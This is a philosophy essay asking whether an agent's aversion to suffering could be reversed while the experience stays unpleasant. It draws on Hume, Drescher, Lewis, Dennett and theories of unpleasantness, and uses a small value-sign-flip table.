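# Whether an agent could be rewired to judge suffering good

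## What reversing the response to suffering would mean

A person who puts a hand on a hot stove feels a burning sensation, finds it unpleasant, wants it to stop and judges it bad. These responses occur together so reliably that they can seem like one event, and philosophers of mind and value disagree about what connects them. Suffering may repel people and strike them as bad because of what it is like, in which case no creature could feel the same thing and welcome it. Or human brains may merely happen to connect the feeling to avoidance and condemnation, in which case a brain wired differently could seek that same feeling and call it good. The answer matters for ethics. That suffering is bad is one of the most widely accepted claims about value, surely in part because nearly everyone recoils from suffering.

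The burn has five parts. The stimulus is heat that damages skin. The sensation is the stinging or throbbing in the palm. The unpleasantness is the way the sensation feels bad, as distinct from its location and whether it stings. The fourth part is the motivation to end the experience, and the fifth is the judgement that it is bad.

Pain researchers already draw the earlier of these distinctions. *The Revised IASP definition of pain* (Raja, Carr and colleagues, 2020), which sets out the official definition of the International Association for the Study of Pain, treats pain and nociception (the nervous system's activity in response to a harmful stimulus) as different phenomena. Carruthers (2023), in *On Valence*, reports that all sides in the philosophical debate distinguish the sensory part of a pain from its negative valence (valence is the positive or negative side of an experience). Clark,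 in *Painfulness is not a quale*, notes that besides the sensation, a typical pain seizes attention, makes the person want it to stop, and may lead to anguish and dread.

Four links join the five parts, and each could in principle change while the others stayed put.

1. *Stimulus to sensation.* Heat on the skin produces a burning feeling. If this link changes, the stove might feel cold, or like nothing.
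2. *Sensation to unpleasantness.* The burning feels bad. If this link changes, the person feels the same heat in the same place and enjoys it.
3. *Unpleasantness to motivation.* Because the burning feels bad, the person tries to end it. If this link changes, the person hates the feeling as much as ever and puts the hand back to get more of it.
4. *Unpleasantness to judgement.* Because the burning feels bad, the person concludes that it is bad. If this link changes, the person hates the feeling, pulls the hand away, and sincerely calls the experience good.

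Only changes to motivation or judgement bear on whether suffering could be welcome. Someone who enjoys the heat of the stove has no unpleasant experience to welcome, and shows only that a sensation most people dislike can please somebody, just as some people enjoy very hot baths. It would be much stranger for someone to hate the heat and go back for more, or to hate it and sincerely approve of it.

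An observer may not be able to tell an agent that enjoys being burned from one that hates it, since both put the hand back on the stove. The same difficulty arises in the clinic and the laboratory, because approach alone does not show how an experience feels to the subject.

Unpleasantness also motivates less of our behavior than it first seems to. Bain (2012), in *What Makes Pains Unpleasant?*, uses an example similar to the burned hand, a foot in a scalding bath, and distinguishes jerking the foot out by reflex from lifting it out because it hurts. Only the person who lifts it out because it hurts acts for a reason, one that makes the action sensible from that person's own point of view. Carruthers goes further and argues from the science of emotion that even many felt urges are not caused by unpleasantness. The brain appraises an event as harmful, and the appraisal separately triggers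 an urge (with pain, to nurse and protect the injured part) and a negative valence. The valence then affects behavior mainly by influencing decisions.

If a surgeon rewired the reflex so that the arm shot towards the stove, the link from unpleasantness to motivation would be intact, and the patient would presumably be horrified by the arm. When a stronger motive overrides the urge to withdraw, that isn't a change either, because the urge is still there. As Bain notes, unpleasant pain can motivate a person who nonetheless endures it for some other reason.

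The scheme assumes that unpleasantness is distinct from wanting it to stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pain* gives the ordinary intuition in favour of this assumption, which is that people want a pain to stop because it is painful, and not the other way round. Some theories of unpleasantness instead identify it with the wish itself. If they are right, unpleasantness and motivation are not two separate things that a link could connect.

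### Removal and reversal

Reversing a response to suffering replaces it with the opposite response, while removing it leaves indifference. If the person with the burned hand lost the motivation to end the pain, they would find it as horrible as before but make no effort to stop it. If that motivation were reversed, they would try to prolong the pain. Their judgement could likewise be removed, leaving them with no view about whether the pain is bad, or reversed, so that they think it is good.

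Evidence that an aversion to suffering can be removed is easier to find than evidence that it can be reversed, and the first does not establish the second. Pain asymbolia, a condition in which people report pain but do not mind it, is often treated as evidence of reversal. A patient's indifference would show at most that the connection between unpleasantness and motivation can break. Unpleasantness might be able to lose its power to repel without ever gaining a power to attract. And if the patient's pain is no longer unpleasant, the break is between sensation and unpleasantness, so the case is not evidence about motivation.

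A reversal also has to concern the experience itself, since people often seek painful things as a means to something else. Swenson's *Pain's Evils* mentions a weightlifter who puts up with "the burn" only to build muscle, and an ascetic who whips herself to atone for sins. We could test the weightlifter's motive by offering her the muscle without the burn and seeing whether she takes it. The ascetic is a harder case because she needs the whipping to hurt. But she still wants the pain as a way to atone, and if she came to believe that her sins were already forgiven, she would lose her reason to whip herself. An agent that valued pain for its own sake would want it, or think it good, even without any further benefit, such as relief, pride, distraction or the pleasure that masochists may find in it.

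This move can be overused. A determined sceptic can invent a hidden purpose for any case, and Swenson objects that being able to redescribe a hypothetical case does not show that it must be described that way. The distinction is useful for questioning each case, but it does not guarantee the answer.

### Pain and suffering

The burned hand is an example of pain, but the question is about suffering. Raja and colleagues define pain as an unpleasant experience, both sensory and emotional, that either goes with real or threatened damage to the body or resembles an experience that does. Grief, dread and nausea can all be suffering without any injury. Pain can also occur without suffering, as when a runner's legs ache during a race that feels wonderful. The ache is then an unpleasant part of an experience that is pleasant overall.

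Suffering here means an experience that is unpleasant overall, whether its source is bodily or emotional. This is close to the view of the philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld, which Brady quotes and rejects in *Why We Should Be Experientialists about Suffering*. Brady defines suffering as an unpleasant feeling together with a present desire that the feeling not be occurring. That is a reasonable account of the word, but it would settle by definition whether the response to suffering can be reversed. Someone who hated a feeling but had no desire for it to stop would not be suffering, so nobody could reverse the response without first abolishing the suffering. We could still ask whether the unpleasant feeling on its own might attract someone. Brady also discusses accounts on which suffering is damage to a person's agency or flourishing, whether or not the person feels it. Those accounts concern something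 other than the felt experience at issue here.

In the wider sense, someone who says they love the burn counts as loving suffering only if the experience as a whole is unpleasant, even with any excitement or relief included.

### "Wanting" and "liking"

Psychologists have terms for some of these distinctions, mostly from work on reward. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, uses "wanting", in quotation marks, to mean incentive salience, a pull towards a reward that depends on the brain's dopamine systems. It often comes in short bursts when a cue for the reward appears, and it can occur without awareness. Wanting without quotation marks is the ordinary desire for a goal, based on what a person remembers and expects. "Liking" is the brain's reaction to a reward's pleasantness, which researchers can detect in facial expressions. For example, infants, apes and rats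 all lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones.

Experimenters could use the faces to measure pleasure separately from pursuit. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) traces this distinction to experiments on rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the relevant regions. The rats never ate, drank or pursued any reward of their own accord, but they still made the normal "liking" faces when experimenters put a sweet solution into their mouths. This contradicted the common view in the 1980s that dopamine produced pleasure, which implied that destroying the dopamine system would spoil the taste of sugar. Stimulating the system made rats work harder for food and eat more of it, but did not increase "liking".

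Human studies support the same conclusion. Drugs that suppress dopamine lower people's ratings of how much they want a reward, including a drug reward, but not of how much they like it. In one experiment that Robinson and Berridge describe, cocaine users could press one button for a dose of cocaine too weak to feel or another for salt water. They insisted that both were worthless but kept choosing the cocaine.

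These findings make it hard to maintain that feeling good and being drawn to something are the same state. They tell us less about suffering, because they separate pleasure from pursuit, and pursuing something without enjoying it is still different from pursuing it because it is awful. Carruthers notes that largely distinct brain networks process positive and negative valence, so findings about pleasure may not apply to pain. Corns (2014), in *Unpleasantness, Motivational Oomph, and Painfulness*, argues that unpleasantness and motivation also each occur without the other, against what she describes as the dominant view among philosophers and pain scientists. *Pleasure and suffering are not conceptual opposites*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that relies on Berridge's work, treats the question as unsettled for physical pain, where the pull on attention and the unpleasantness may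 be inseparable in practice.

"Wanting" is also a weak sort of seeking for this purpose. An addict can feel an overwhelming pull towards a drug while sincerely wishing to be free of it, which is nearly the reverse of judging the drug good. "Wanting" can also be directed at a cue. The rats in *Wanting what hurts* (2025) climbed over a barrier to reach a rod that shocked them, but they may have "wanted" the rod and not the shocks.

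### The two theses

The reversal thesis is the claim that an experience could stay just as unpleasant while the agent sought it and judged it good for its own sake. In the stove example, a person would find the burn as unpleasant as anyone else does, but would touch the stove just to feel it and would think that feeling it was good in itself.

In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Gary Drescher, July 18, 2016* (2016), Drescher, an artificial intelligence researcher, suggests that humans have built-in tendencies to pursue some sensations and avoid others. On his view, pain seems "intrinsically" undesirable because people notice their own avoidance and mistake it for a property of the pain. If that is right, nothing in the sensation itself rules out a different tendency. Much of the dispute is about whether the sensation would still be *unpleasant* after the change.

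The resistance thesis is that the nature of unpleasant experience prevents an agent's response to it from being reversed while the experience stays the same. Its defenders can accept that people choose to be burned, but they hold that whenever someone seems to welcome suffering for its own sake, either the feeling has become less unpleasant or the person is really welcoming something else.

The condition "while it stays as it is" is hard to meet, because beliefs about pain can also affect the pain itself. Carruthers cites evidence that expecting something to be painful makes it more painful, and that expecting relief brings some. Coming to think of a burn as good might therefore make it hurt less, and being content with a milder pain would not be a reversal.

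There are also positions between the theses. Someone could hold that motivation can be reversed but judgement cannot, so that an agent might be built to pursue agony but would always, on reflection, think it bad. Conversely, a person could flee every pain but believe, perhaps because of some theory, that pain is good.

### Three senses of "can"

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from the word "can", which has three relevant senses. The first covers what can happen in human brains as they are, through learning, drugs, injury or electrical stimulation. The second covers anything the laws of nature allow, so the agent could be an animal with a different evolutionary history or something deliberately built. Living on grass is impossible for humans but possible in this second sense, because cows do it. The third covers what is possible in any world, including worlds with other laws. Moving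 faster than light does in a vacuum is possible only in this sense, and a four-sided triangle is impossible in all three.

If reversal is possible in a narrow sense, it is also possible in every broader sense. One human patient who met every condition of the reversal thesis would show that reversal is possible for human brains, and therefore under the laws of nature and in at least one possible world. If no patient or laboratory animal ever sought an experience for its unpleasantness, reversal could still be possible in the broader senses, because human and rodent brains might simply lack the necessary connections.

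Because the resistance thesis appeals to the nature of unpleasant experience, it is a claim about every possible world. Its defender therefore needs an argument about what unpleasantness is, as well as a record of failed attempts to reverse the response. A more cautious defender could limit the thesis to what the laws of nature allow, or to human beings. That would be easier to support with experiments, but the defender would be conceding that suffering could in principle attract the one who feels it.

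## The argument that any motivational response can be reversed

The main argument for the reversal thesis is about causes and effects in general, and it would apply just as well to hunger or a fear of heights. For the burned hand, it has three premises.

1. *Mechanism.* The unpleasantness of the burn causes the person to avoid it, and some mechanism in the brain carries that causal connection.
2. *Separability.* A cause and its effect are distinct, so the same cause could have had a different effect, including the opposite one.
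3. *Stability.* Changing what lies downstream of an experience leaves the experience as it was.

If all of these are true, someone could feel the burn with its unpleasantness unchanged and pursue it. This conclusion is only about motivation. Under the reversal thesis, the agent could also judge the burn good for its own sake. To support that claim, a defender of the thesis has to repeat the argument with judgement in place of avoidance.

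### The mechanism between feeling and response

In the chapter *From Pain to Suffering*, the artificial intelligence researcher Marvin Minsky asks how an event as simple as stubbing a toe can distort the rest of a person's thinking, so that the wish to escape the pain pushes every other goal aside. He proposes that a pain activates a certain set of mental resources if it is intense enough and lasts long enough, and that these have further effects. If that is roughly right, a pain leads to a response through intermediate processes, and those processes can differ between creatures.

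The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Rules by which to judge of causes and effects*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), gives a test that points the same way. If something exists for a while "in its full perfection" without producing its effect, it is not the sole cause of that effect, and something else must be assisting it. Someone deep in conversation may have a throbbing tooth for several minutes before doing anything about it. If the tooth was just as unpleasant all along, the unpleasantness needed help to produce the response. (Whether it really was as unpleasant while the person was distracted is open to doubt.)

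Carruthers's view complicates this premise. He holds that the brain's appraisal of harm produces the urge and the unpleasantness separately. An engineer could still rewire the path from the appraisal to the urge, but the resulting agent would pursue damage and find it unpleasant as a side effect. The reversal thesis requires an agent that seeks the unpleasant experience itself. To build one, an engineer would have to change how expected unpleasantness affects decisions.

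### Hume on causes and their effects

The separability premise comes from Hume. In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, he argues that a person can learn nothing about an object's effects just by inspecting it, without past experience of anything similar. Adam, even with perfect powers of reasoning on his first day, could not have told from the fluidity and transparency of water that it would suffocate him. Someone who had never seen a collision could not tell that one billiard ball would set another moving, because it is just as easy to conceive of both balls coming to rest or the first rolling straight back. Hume concludes that "every effect is a distinct event from its cause".

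Hume gives a more general form of the reasoning behind this in *Why a cause is always necessary*. Distinct ideas are separable, and the ideas of a cause and its effect are distinct, so we can conceive of the cause without the effect. Whatever we can conceive separately in this way involves no contradiction, so no argument from ideas alone can rule it out. Hume is arguing there against the principle that everything that begins to exist must have a cause, but the same steps apply to the claim that a particular cause must have a particular effect. In the *Rules* he writes that "Any thing may produce any thing", and he includes acts of will among the things that might arise from any source. By that reasoning, before experience we could not tell from the burn itself that a burn leads to a will to end it rather than prolong it.

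Hume himself describes a reversal, though it concerns love and hatred. In *Of benevolence and anger*, he considers the hypothesis that love is the desire for another person's happiness, and hatred the desire for their misery. He rejects it because people can love or hate for a considerable time without thinking about the other person's happiness or misery, and the desire arises only when the thought does. He concludes that the desire is separate from the feeling, and that the "original constitution of the mind" connects them. He then says that this connection might have been missing, or "entirely revers'd". *Notes on Hume's Treatise* explains this as meaning that we might have been angry at those we love and benevolent to those we hate.

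Hume's argument about love may not apply to pain. He first uses an ordinary observation to separate the feeling of love from the desire that goes with it, and only then claims that the link could be reversed. The same argument for pain would need an example of someone who finds a pain unpleasant but has no wish to be rid of it. Such examples are much harder to find than examples of lovers who are thinking about something else. The aversion that goes with pain is also about the pain itself, whereas the desire that goes with love is about something outside the feeling, namely how another person's life goes.

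Hume also noticed that a feeling might clash with the reversed desire attached to it. Love is pleasant, for example, but a wish to harm someone is not. He answered that nature could have changed how the desire feels without changing what it aims at. An agent built to crave burns would raise the same problem. If the craving were enjoyable, the pleasure might outweigh the unpleasantness of the burn, and the experience as a whole would no longer be suffering. The builder would have to give the agent a craving with little pleasure in it.

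In *Of the direct passions*, Hume attributes the pursuit of pleasure and avoidance of pain to "an original instinct", which he treats as a basic fact about people. He adds that some desires, such as hunger, lust and the wish to see enemies punished, arise from a natural impulse he calls "perfectly unaccountable" rather than from pleasure or pain. A mind with an impulse towards pain would be odd, but Hume's psychology already allows for impulses that cannot be explained.

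In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, Hume imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man says he wants to stay healthy because sickness is painful, but he can give no reason why he hates pain. This fits both the reversal thesis and value realism, the view that some things are good or bad whatever anyone's attitude to them. A defender of the reversal thesis could take it to mean that people just happen to hate pain and might have been otherwise. Value realists would also expect the man's reasons to stop at pain, since every chain of reasons has to stop somewhere, as Hume himself points out, and they think the badness of pain is reason enough to hate it.

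Separability shows at most that a burn could attract someone in the broadest sense of "could", which includes worlds with different laws of nature. Even that relies on treating what we can conceive as possible, and people sometimes seem to conceive of impossible things. A schoolchild, for example, may easily imagine that there is a largest prime number. The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch argues that pain is an exception to Hume's rule, because the feeling of it makes avoidance intelligible, whereas the sight of a billiard ball could never make its effects intelligible.

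### Drescher's account

Hume called the avoidance of pain an instinct and didn't explain it further. In Open Philanthropy's notes, Drescher describes the mechanism in more detail, distinguishing two designs. A situation-action system has a ready-made response for each kind of situation. Thermostats work this way, and insects may too. A prediction-value system represents the possible outcomes of each available action, assigns them values, and takes the action with the highest expected value, which is the average of the outcomes' values weighted by their probabilities.

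An engineer could reverse either design, with very different results. A thermostat with its two settings swapped heats a warm room and lets a cold one get colder. Rewiring a reflex so that the arm shoots towards the stove is the same kind of change, and the rest of the mind still works as usual. In a prediction-value system, the engineer would change the values and leave the predictions alone. The system would still correctly predict that touching a hot stove causes a burn, but it would use that prediction to get burned. It might cross the room, unlock the kitchen and turn on the stove. This looks much more like seeking a burn than the rewired reflex does.

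Drescher suspects that a pure situation-action system has no conscious experience, though he allows that people have some programming of this kind, such as the sneeze, and that there is something it is like to sneeze. He thinks conscious experience requires at least a system that models the world in a way that could be part of a full prediction-value system. The notes also raise the possibility that prediction could be separated from valuation, as may happen in athymhormia, a condition in which people lose nearly all drive of their own. Drescher cites pain asymbolia as possible evidence that pain and avoidance can be separated too. In both conditions, a motivational response would be removed rather than reversed.

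Drescher's account of judgement conflicts with what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on pleasure calls a "simple picture", in which pain is bad and aversive in itself, and this explains why people avoid it and why they have reason to. Drescher reverses the order of explanation. He holds that people have a built-in tendency to avoid pain, and that when they observe this avoidance in themselves, they mistakenly interpret it as the "intrinsic undesirability" of pain.

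If Drescher is right, the judgement would not need separate rewiring. Someone with a built-in tendency to pursue pain would observe that pursuit, make the same mistake in the opposite direction, and conclude just as confidently that pain is intrinsically desirable. Drescher's account therefore covers both halves of the reversal thesis together, whereas Hume's argument about causes has to be applied to each half separately.

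Katz (2008) questions whether people can make this kind of mistake about pleasure and suffering. Philosophers who accuse people of projecting value on to the world usually mean the outward world. A person disgusted by a spider, for example, treats the disgustingness as a feature of the spider. Katz notes that the accusation even seems to presuppose some real value for people to project, and that many have thought this value comes from the real goodness of pleasure and the real badness of suffering. Drescher can reply that people project a tendency, and that a tendency to avoid something can exist without any badness.

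Drescher still has to explain why people mistake this tendency for badness when they don't make the same mistake about other tendencies. People blink at a puff of air, for example, without concluding that puffs of air are intrinsically bad. He could answer that blinking is a situation-action response, and that people make the mistake only when the brain has assigned a value to an outcome. I think this answer is better than saying that the burn feels awful and the puff of air doesn't, which would bring back the felt badness he set out to explain away.

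### A chooser with four outcomes

A very small prediction-value system can show how little a reversal requires. The system in this example has four possible outcomes, always predicts them correctly, and chooses the available outcome with the highest value.

| Values | Burn | Ache | Nothing | Sweetness | Choice from all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −8 | −1 | 0 | +5 | Sweetness |
| Add 10 to each | +2 | +9 | +10 | +15 | Sweetness |
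| Multiply each by −1 | +8 | +1 | 0 | −5 | Burn |

With the original values, the chooser takes the sweetness. If the only options are the burn and the ache, it takes the ache. Adding 10 to every value changes neither choice, because the differences between values stay the same. Choices involving gambles stay the same too. Suppose the chooser must either accept the ache or toss a coin for the burn or the sweetness. The coin toss has an expected value of −1.5 and the ache has a value of −1, so the chooser takes the ache. After the addition, the coin toss has an expected value of 8.5 and the ache has a value of 9, so the chooser still takes the ache.

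Multiplying every value by −1 reverses the chooser's whole order of preference. The chooser now takes the burn, prefers an ache to nothing, and takes the sweetness only when there is no alternative. The coin toss is worth 1.5 and the ache 1, so the chooser tosses the coin rather than take the ache. An engineer who wanted to reverse only one response could change the burn from −8 to +8 and leave the other numbers alone. The chooser would then take the burn over the sweetness, and would behave as before whenever no burn was on offer.

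Motivation is easy to reverse in a mechanism. No law of nature prevents a system from seeking damage to itself as competently as most systems avoid it. Human brains may be harder to change, since they may not contain a single number whose sign an engineer could flip.

A minus sign in the table shows that an outcome ranks below "nothing", which starts at zero. It does not represent suffering. The second row has no negative values, yet the chooser avoids the burn exactly as before. If negative numbers were unpleasant feelings, an engineer could abolish all the system's suffering by adding the same number to every value, without changing anything the system does. If the engineer instead added 10 to everything except "nothing", the burn would have a value of +2 and "nothing" would stay at 0, so the chooser would take a burn over no experience at all.

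The table doesn't show how a burn feels to the chooser, or whether it feels like anything. The last row could describe a chooser that finds the burn as awful as ever, one that now finds it delightful, or one that has no feelings. Only the first would be an example of what the reversal thesis describes.

An engineer could also produce the behavior in the last row without changing the values. The chooser could keep its original −8, −1, 0 and +5 and follow a new rule of taking the *lowest* available value. No test of its choices would distinguish it from the chooser with the multiplied values. Suppose the stored value of an outcome is how that outcome feels. Then the chooser with the new rule would seek a burn that felt as bad as before, while the one with the multiplied values would enjoy it. If the feeling instead depends on the value and the rule together, both would enjoy the burn. Whether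 the reversal changes the feeling therefore depends on which part of the mechanism the feeling belongs to, and we cannot determine that from the choices.

### Whether the experience stays the same

Hume's rules lead to the same difficulty. Hume held that when two similar causes have different effects, some difference between the causes must explain it. If two people touch the stove, and one pulls away while the other presses down, something about them differs. A defender of the reversal thesis has to locate the difference in the processes that follow the feeling. A defender of the resistance thesis will say that the burn feels different to each of them. Separability doesn't help decide between these views, because it concerns what the same cause could do, and they disagree about whether the cause is the same.

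One could try to defend stability with another of Hume's rules, that a cause comes before its effect. If the response comes after the feeling, changing the response cannot alter a feeling that has already occurred. That may be right for a single instant, but a burn goes on hurting, and what a person does or expects in the first second may affect how it feels in the tenth. The argument also assumes that the feeling is complete before any of its effects begin.

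Rachels (1998), in *Hedonic value*, argues that unpleasant experiences are unpleasant intrinsically, rather than because of some outside condition, such as a person's motivation to end them. This view gives the most support to a reversal of motivation, because it implies that the motivation could change while the unpleasantness remained. But Rachels also thinks that a severely painful experience gives the person who has it evidence that it is bad in some way. An agent that kept the feeling would presumably keep this evidence too, so judging the pain good would go against the evidence and look like an error.

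Drescher's own ideas about consciousness fit stability less well. His book *Good and Real*, which sketches computational models of consciousness and choice, compares the felt qualities of experience to gensyms, a kind of symbol in the programming language Lisp. A program can check whether two gensyms are the same, but it can find nothing inside them. Similarly, a person can tell red from green without any access to how the brain computes either. Open Philanthropy's notes suggest that a richer version of the model might cover pain. A rewired person could then recognise the burn as the same sensation they used to have, without necessarily finding it as unpleasant. If the burn seemed bad only because they mistook their avoidance of it for a property of the sensation, then the seeming badness should disappear along with the avoidance.

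Drescher also proposes that sensations and thoughts are unconscious when they first occur, and that people become conscious of them when the brain replays a recording of them, using a mechanism he calls the Cartesian Camcorder. The recordings draw on the person's concepts and include how the event relates to the person, so a recording of a burn might include the recoil from it. Rewiring the recoil into an approach would then change both the recording and the conscious experience. I don't think this refutes stability, since Drescher describes his intuitions about which algorithms produce consciousness as pre-theoretical. But it does mean that a person could accept nearly everything he says about motivation and still doubt that the reversed agent would be suffering.

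Hume, making a different point, observed that every husband must have a wife, but that it does not follow that every man must be married. A man who divorces still exists but is no longer a husband. For the reversal argument to work, an unpleasant feeling has to be like the man, who survives the loss of the relationship. Functionalists, who hold that a mental state is what it is because of its typical causes and effects, think that "unpleasant" is more like "husband". In their view, the rewired person might still have a sensation of heat in the palm, but it would no longer be unpleasant without its usual effects. The argument from causes and effects depends on the undefended assumption that functionalists are wrong.

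## What makes an experience unpleasant, and whether rewiring would change it

Whether a rewired person would still be suffering depends on what makes an experience unpleasant. Philosophers have given at least half a dozen answers, which have different implications for whether an engineer could reverse a person's motivation or judgement without changing the unpleasantness. Functionalism poses the most direct challenge to the argument from causes and effects.

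### Functionalism and the madman

On the simplest functionalist view, pain is any state that injury tends to cause and that tends to make the person wince, lose their train of thought, try to escape and believe that they are in pain. The physical make-up of the state doesn't matter. In "Mad Pain and Martian Pain" (1980), the philosopher David Lewis imagined a Martian without nerves like ours. When someone pinches its skin, small cavities in its feet inflate, and it groans, writhes and tries to make the pinching stop. It seems wrong to deny that the Martian is in pain just because its insides are unfamiliar, and functionalists can say that it is in pain.

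Suppose an engineer rewires a person so that a burn makes them press harder on the stove. The burn has lost the effect that seems most central to pain, so a functionalist will probably deny that it is still unpleasant. But pain's functional role has many parts. If the engineer reverses only the motivation, the person still winces, dreads each burn and can't think about anything else. A functionalist who gives the wincing and the dread enough weight could accept that this person is suffering.

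Reversing the judgement that pain is bad is easier. Pain's role includes the belief that one is in pain, but the belief that it is bad is a further opinion. Someone who screams, recoils and begs for relief is in a state that does nearly everything pain does, even if they sincerely call it good.

Lewis found simple functionalism too strict because he thought a person could feel pain that did almost none of what pain usually does. He described a madman whose pain comes from moderate exercise on an empty stomach. It turns his mind to mathematics and makes him cross his legs and snap his fingers, and he has no wish to prevent or stop it. The madman doesn't mind his pain, but he doesn't seek it either. Lewis's theory would still count it as pain if he went running before breakfast to get more of it.

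The theory defines pain for a population as whatever state plays the role of pain in most of its members. An individual is in pain if they are in the state that is pain for the appropriate population, normally their own species. Philosophers traditionally suppose, as an example, that this state in humans is the firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre. On that assumption, the madman is in pain because his C-fibres are firing, whatever they make him do.

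Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, compares such a person to a faulty calculator. In a mass-produced model, a certain hardware state counts as having a particular number in memory because of what that state does in calculators of that model. If a manufacturing defect gives the same state different effects in one calculator, Lewis thinks we would rightly say that it still has the number in its memory.

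Lewis (1983) argues in *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"* that having pain and feeling pain are the same thing, so a theory about which states are pain is also a theory about how those states feel. On his view, the madman's pain hurts, so a critic can't answer that the madman has a state that deserves the name "pain" but doesn't hurt him.

It follows that a single human whom an engineer rewired to seek burns could still find them painful, but a whole species could not be like that. If burns had always caused a state that made nearly all members of a species press harder on the stove, that state would not be pain, because pain in a species is whatever state mostly leads to escape. Most members of a species can't have abnormal pain, for the same reason that most pupils in a class can't score above the class's median. Lewis accepts this consequence, writing that "such failures cannot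 be too common". Goff's *You Can't be Both a Qualia Realist & a Moral Anti-Realist* places a character called Inverted Ian in a universe where pain attracts and pleasure repels. On Lewis's theory, Ian would not be in pain if everyone there were like him.

Lewis thinks we should interpret a being in isolation if there are no others of its kind. A unique machine that sought burns would therefore have no normal relatives to make its state count as pain, so, like the species, it would not be a reversed agent. To produce one, the engineer would have to start with a member of a species that normally avoids burns.

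Lewis's theory implies that how a burn feels depends on other people, which is strange. Suppose two agents, identical down to the last atom, each press a hand to a stove. One is a rewired human, and the other belongs to the species that has always sought burns. According to the theory, the human is in pain and the other isn't. Lewis himself saw the force of this objection, since a person's mental states seem to be intrinsic to that person. He presented the theory as a compromise between this intuition and the intuition that a state can sometimes fail to play its usual role, but the compromise is hard to accept as an account of how a burn feels.

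The philosopher Daniel Dennett doubted that any fixed feeling lies beneath a person's reactions. In a 1988 essay, he imagined two coffee tasters who have both stopped enjoying their company's coffee. One says that the coffee tastes the same but he no longer likes the taste. The other says that his preferences haven't changed but the coffee now tastes different to him. Dennett argued that neither man could tell by introspection whether he was right, and he questioned whether there was any fact for them to be right about. If an experience doesn't exist apart from a person's reactions, memories and associations, then an engineer who changes these also changes the experience.

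A rewired person might report that burns feel exactly as bad as before, except that he now craves them. He would be like Dennett's taster who says that the flavour is the same. Dennett's argument gives a reason to doubt that the burn would feel *exactly* the same after the rewiring, but it doesn't show that the burn would stop being unpleasant. And not every change in behaviour changes how an experience feels. Someone whose arm is paralysed but not numb can't pull it off a stove, and nobody thinks the burn hurts less because of that.

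### Unpleasantness as a way of feeling

Felt-quality theorists think an experience is unpleasant because of how it feels, regardless of what it makes the person do. In *The Dilemma for Attitude Theories of Pleasure*, Pallies and Dietz state the theory for pleasure in two parts, and the same form fits unpleasantness. First, there is a set of phenomenal properties, or ways of feeling, such that an experience is unpleasant if and only if it has at least one of them. Second, the experience is unpleasant because it has such a property.

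The best argument that unpleasantness depends on how an experience feels is that the alternative is hard to make sense of. Pallies and Dietz describe Bob, who has painful haemorrhoids, loses his job, walks home through freezing rain, breaks a toe, and hears from his girlfriend that she is leaving him. Twin Bob's day feels exactly the same, including the voice in his head telling him he is a fraud. If unpleasantness did not depend on how experiences feel, Twin Bob could be having a delightful day. Kahane, in *Pain, Dislike, and Experience*, calls this "hedonic inversion", and he too thinks it makes no sense.

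In hedonic inversion, Twin Bob's experiences would feel like Bob's and yet be pleasant. The reversal thesis instead describes an agent whose burn would stay unpleasant, so a philosopher who rejects hedonic inversion can still accept the reversal thesis. That rejection also commits the philosopher to holding that any agent whose total experience matches an ordinary burn victim's is suffering, even if the agent then reaches for the stove again.

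A person's total experience includes felt wishes as well as sensations. An ordinary burn comes with a felt wish for it to stop, so an agent with exactly the same total experience has that wish too, yet keeps a hand on the stove. This sounds more like someone horrified at losing control of their body than someone who welcomes burns. To get an agent that welcomes them, the engineer must replace the felt wish with a felt craving, which changes the total experience. A felt-quality theorist who accepts the reversal thesis therefore has to claim that the unpleasantness is a separable part of the total experience and remains when the wish is replaced.

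The main objection to felt-quality theories, known as the heterogeneity problem, is that unpleasant experiences don't seem to have any feeling in common. Moen (2012), in *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, illustrates their variety with headaches, car sickness, paper cuts, guilt, boredom and the smell of sour milk. According to Emotion Researcher's *Valence*, Bramble rejects the objection and holds that all unpleasant experiences are unpleasant in the same way.

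Moen argues, less bluntly, that pleasure and pain are opposite sides of a single dimension along which experiences vary. Loudness is similar, since a violin and a drill sound nothing alike but one can still be louder than the other. Kahane compares unpleasantness to being coloured, since crimson and turquoise look very different but are both colours. These replies seem good enough to keep the theory plausible, though they make the shared feeling harder to identify by introspection than its defenders might like.

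A dimension of this kind involves no particular motivation. Moen thinks people can already feel a mild pain without wanting it to end. On this theory, the engineer could reverse the motivation or the judgement and leave the burn just as unpleasant, unless the feeling itself compels avoidance, as defenders of the "phenomenal powers" view believe.

### Unpleasantness as dislike

Desire theorists explain unpleasantness by a person's attitude to a sensation. Heathwood (2006), in *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*, develops the theory for pleasure and endorses a matching account of pain. On that account, a sensation is unpleasant at a given moment if and only if the person intrinsically desires, at that moment, that it not be occurring. To desire something intrinsically is to desire it for its own sake, so wanting to feel alcohol sting a cut because the sting is a sign that it is working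 doesn't make the sting pleasant.

This solves the heterogeneity problem. A bee sting and a headache can feel entirely different, yet both are unpleasant because the person wants to be rid of them. It also explains why pleasure and unpleasantness are opposites, since wanting something to occur is the opposite of wanting it not to occur. Heathwood points out that most pairs of felt qualities, such as the sounds of middle C on a piano and F sharp on a banjo, are not opposites.

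People ordinarily think they want a pain to stop *because* it is painful, which counts against the desire theory. Moen makes the same point with pancakes. If a pleasant taste is just a taste that a person desires, then "I desire pancakes because they are pleasurable" means "I desire pancakes because I desire them". A desire theorist can answer that people want pancakes for their sweetness, but Moen replies that this leaves open why they like sweetness.

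Pallies and Dietz argue that desire theorists face a problem whether or not the relevant desire always comes with some characteristic feeling. If it doesn't, two people could have exactly the same experiences and opposite desires, so Twin Bob could have his delightful day after all. If it does, desire theorists also need a feeling, or a family of feelings, that accompanies every unpleasant experience, and therefore can no longer use the heterogeneity problem against their rivals.

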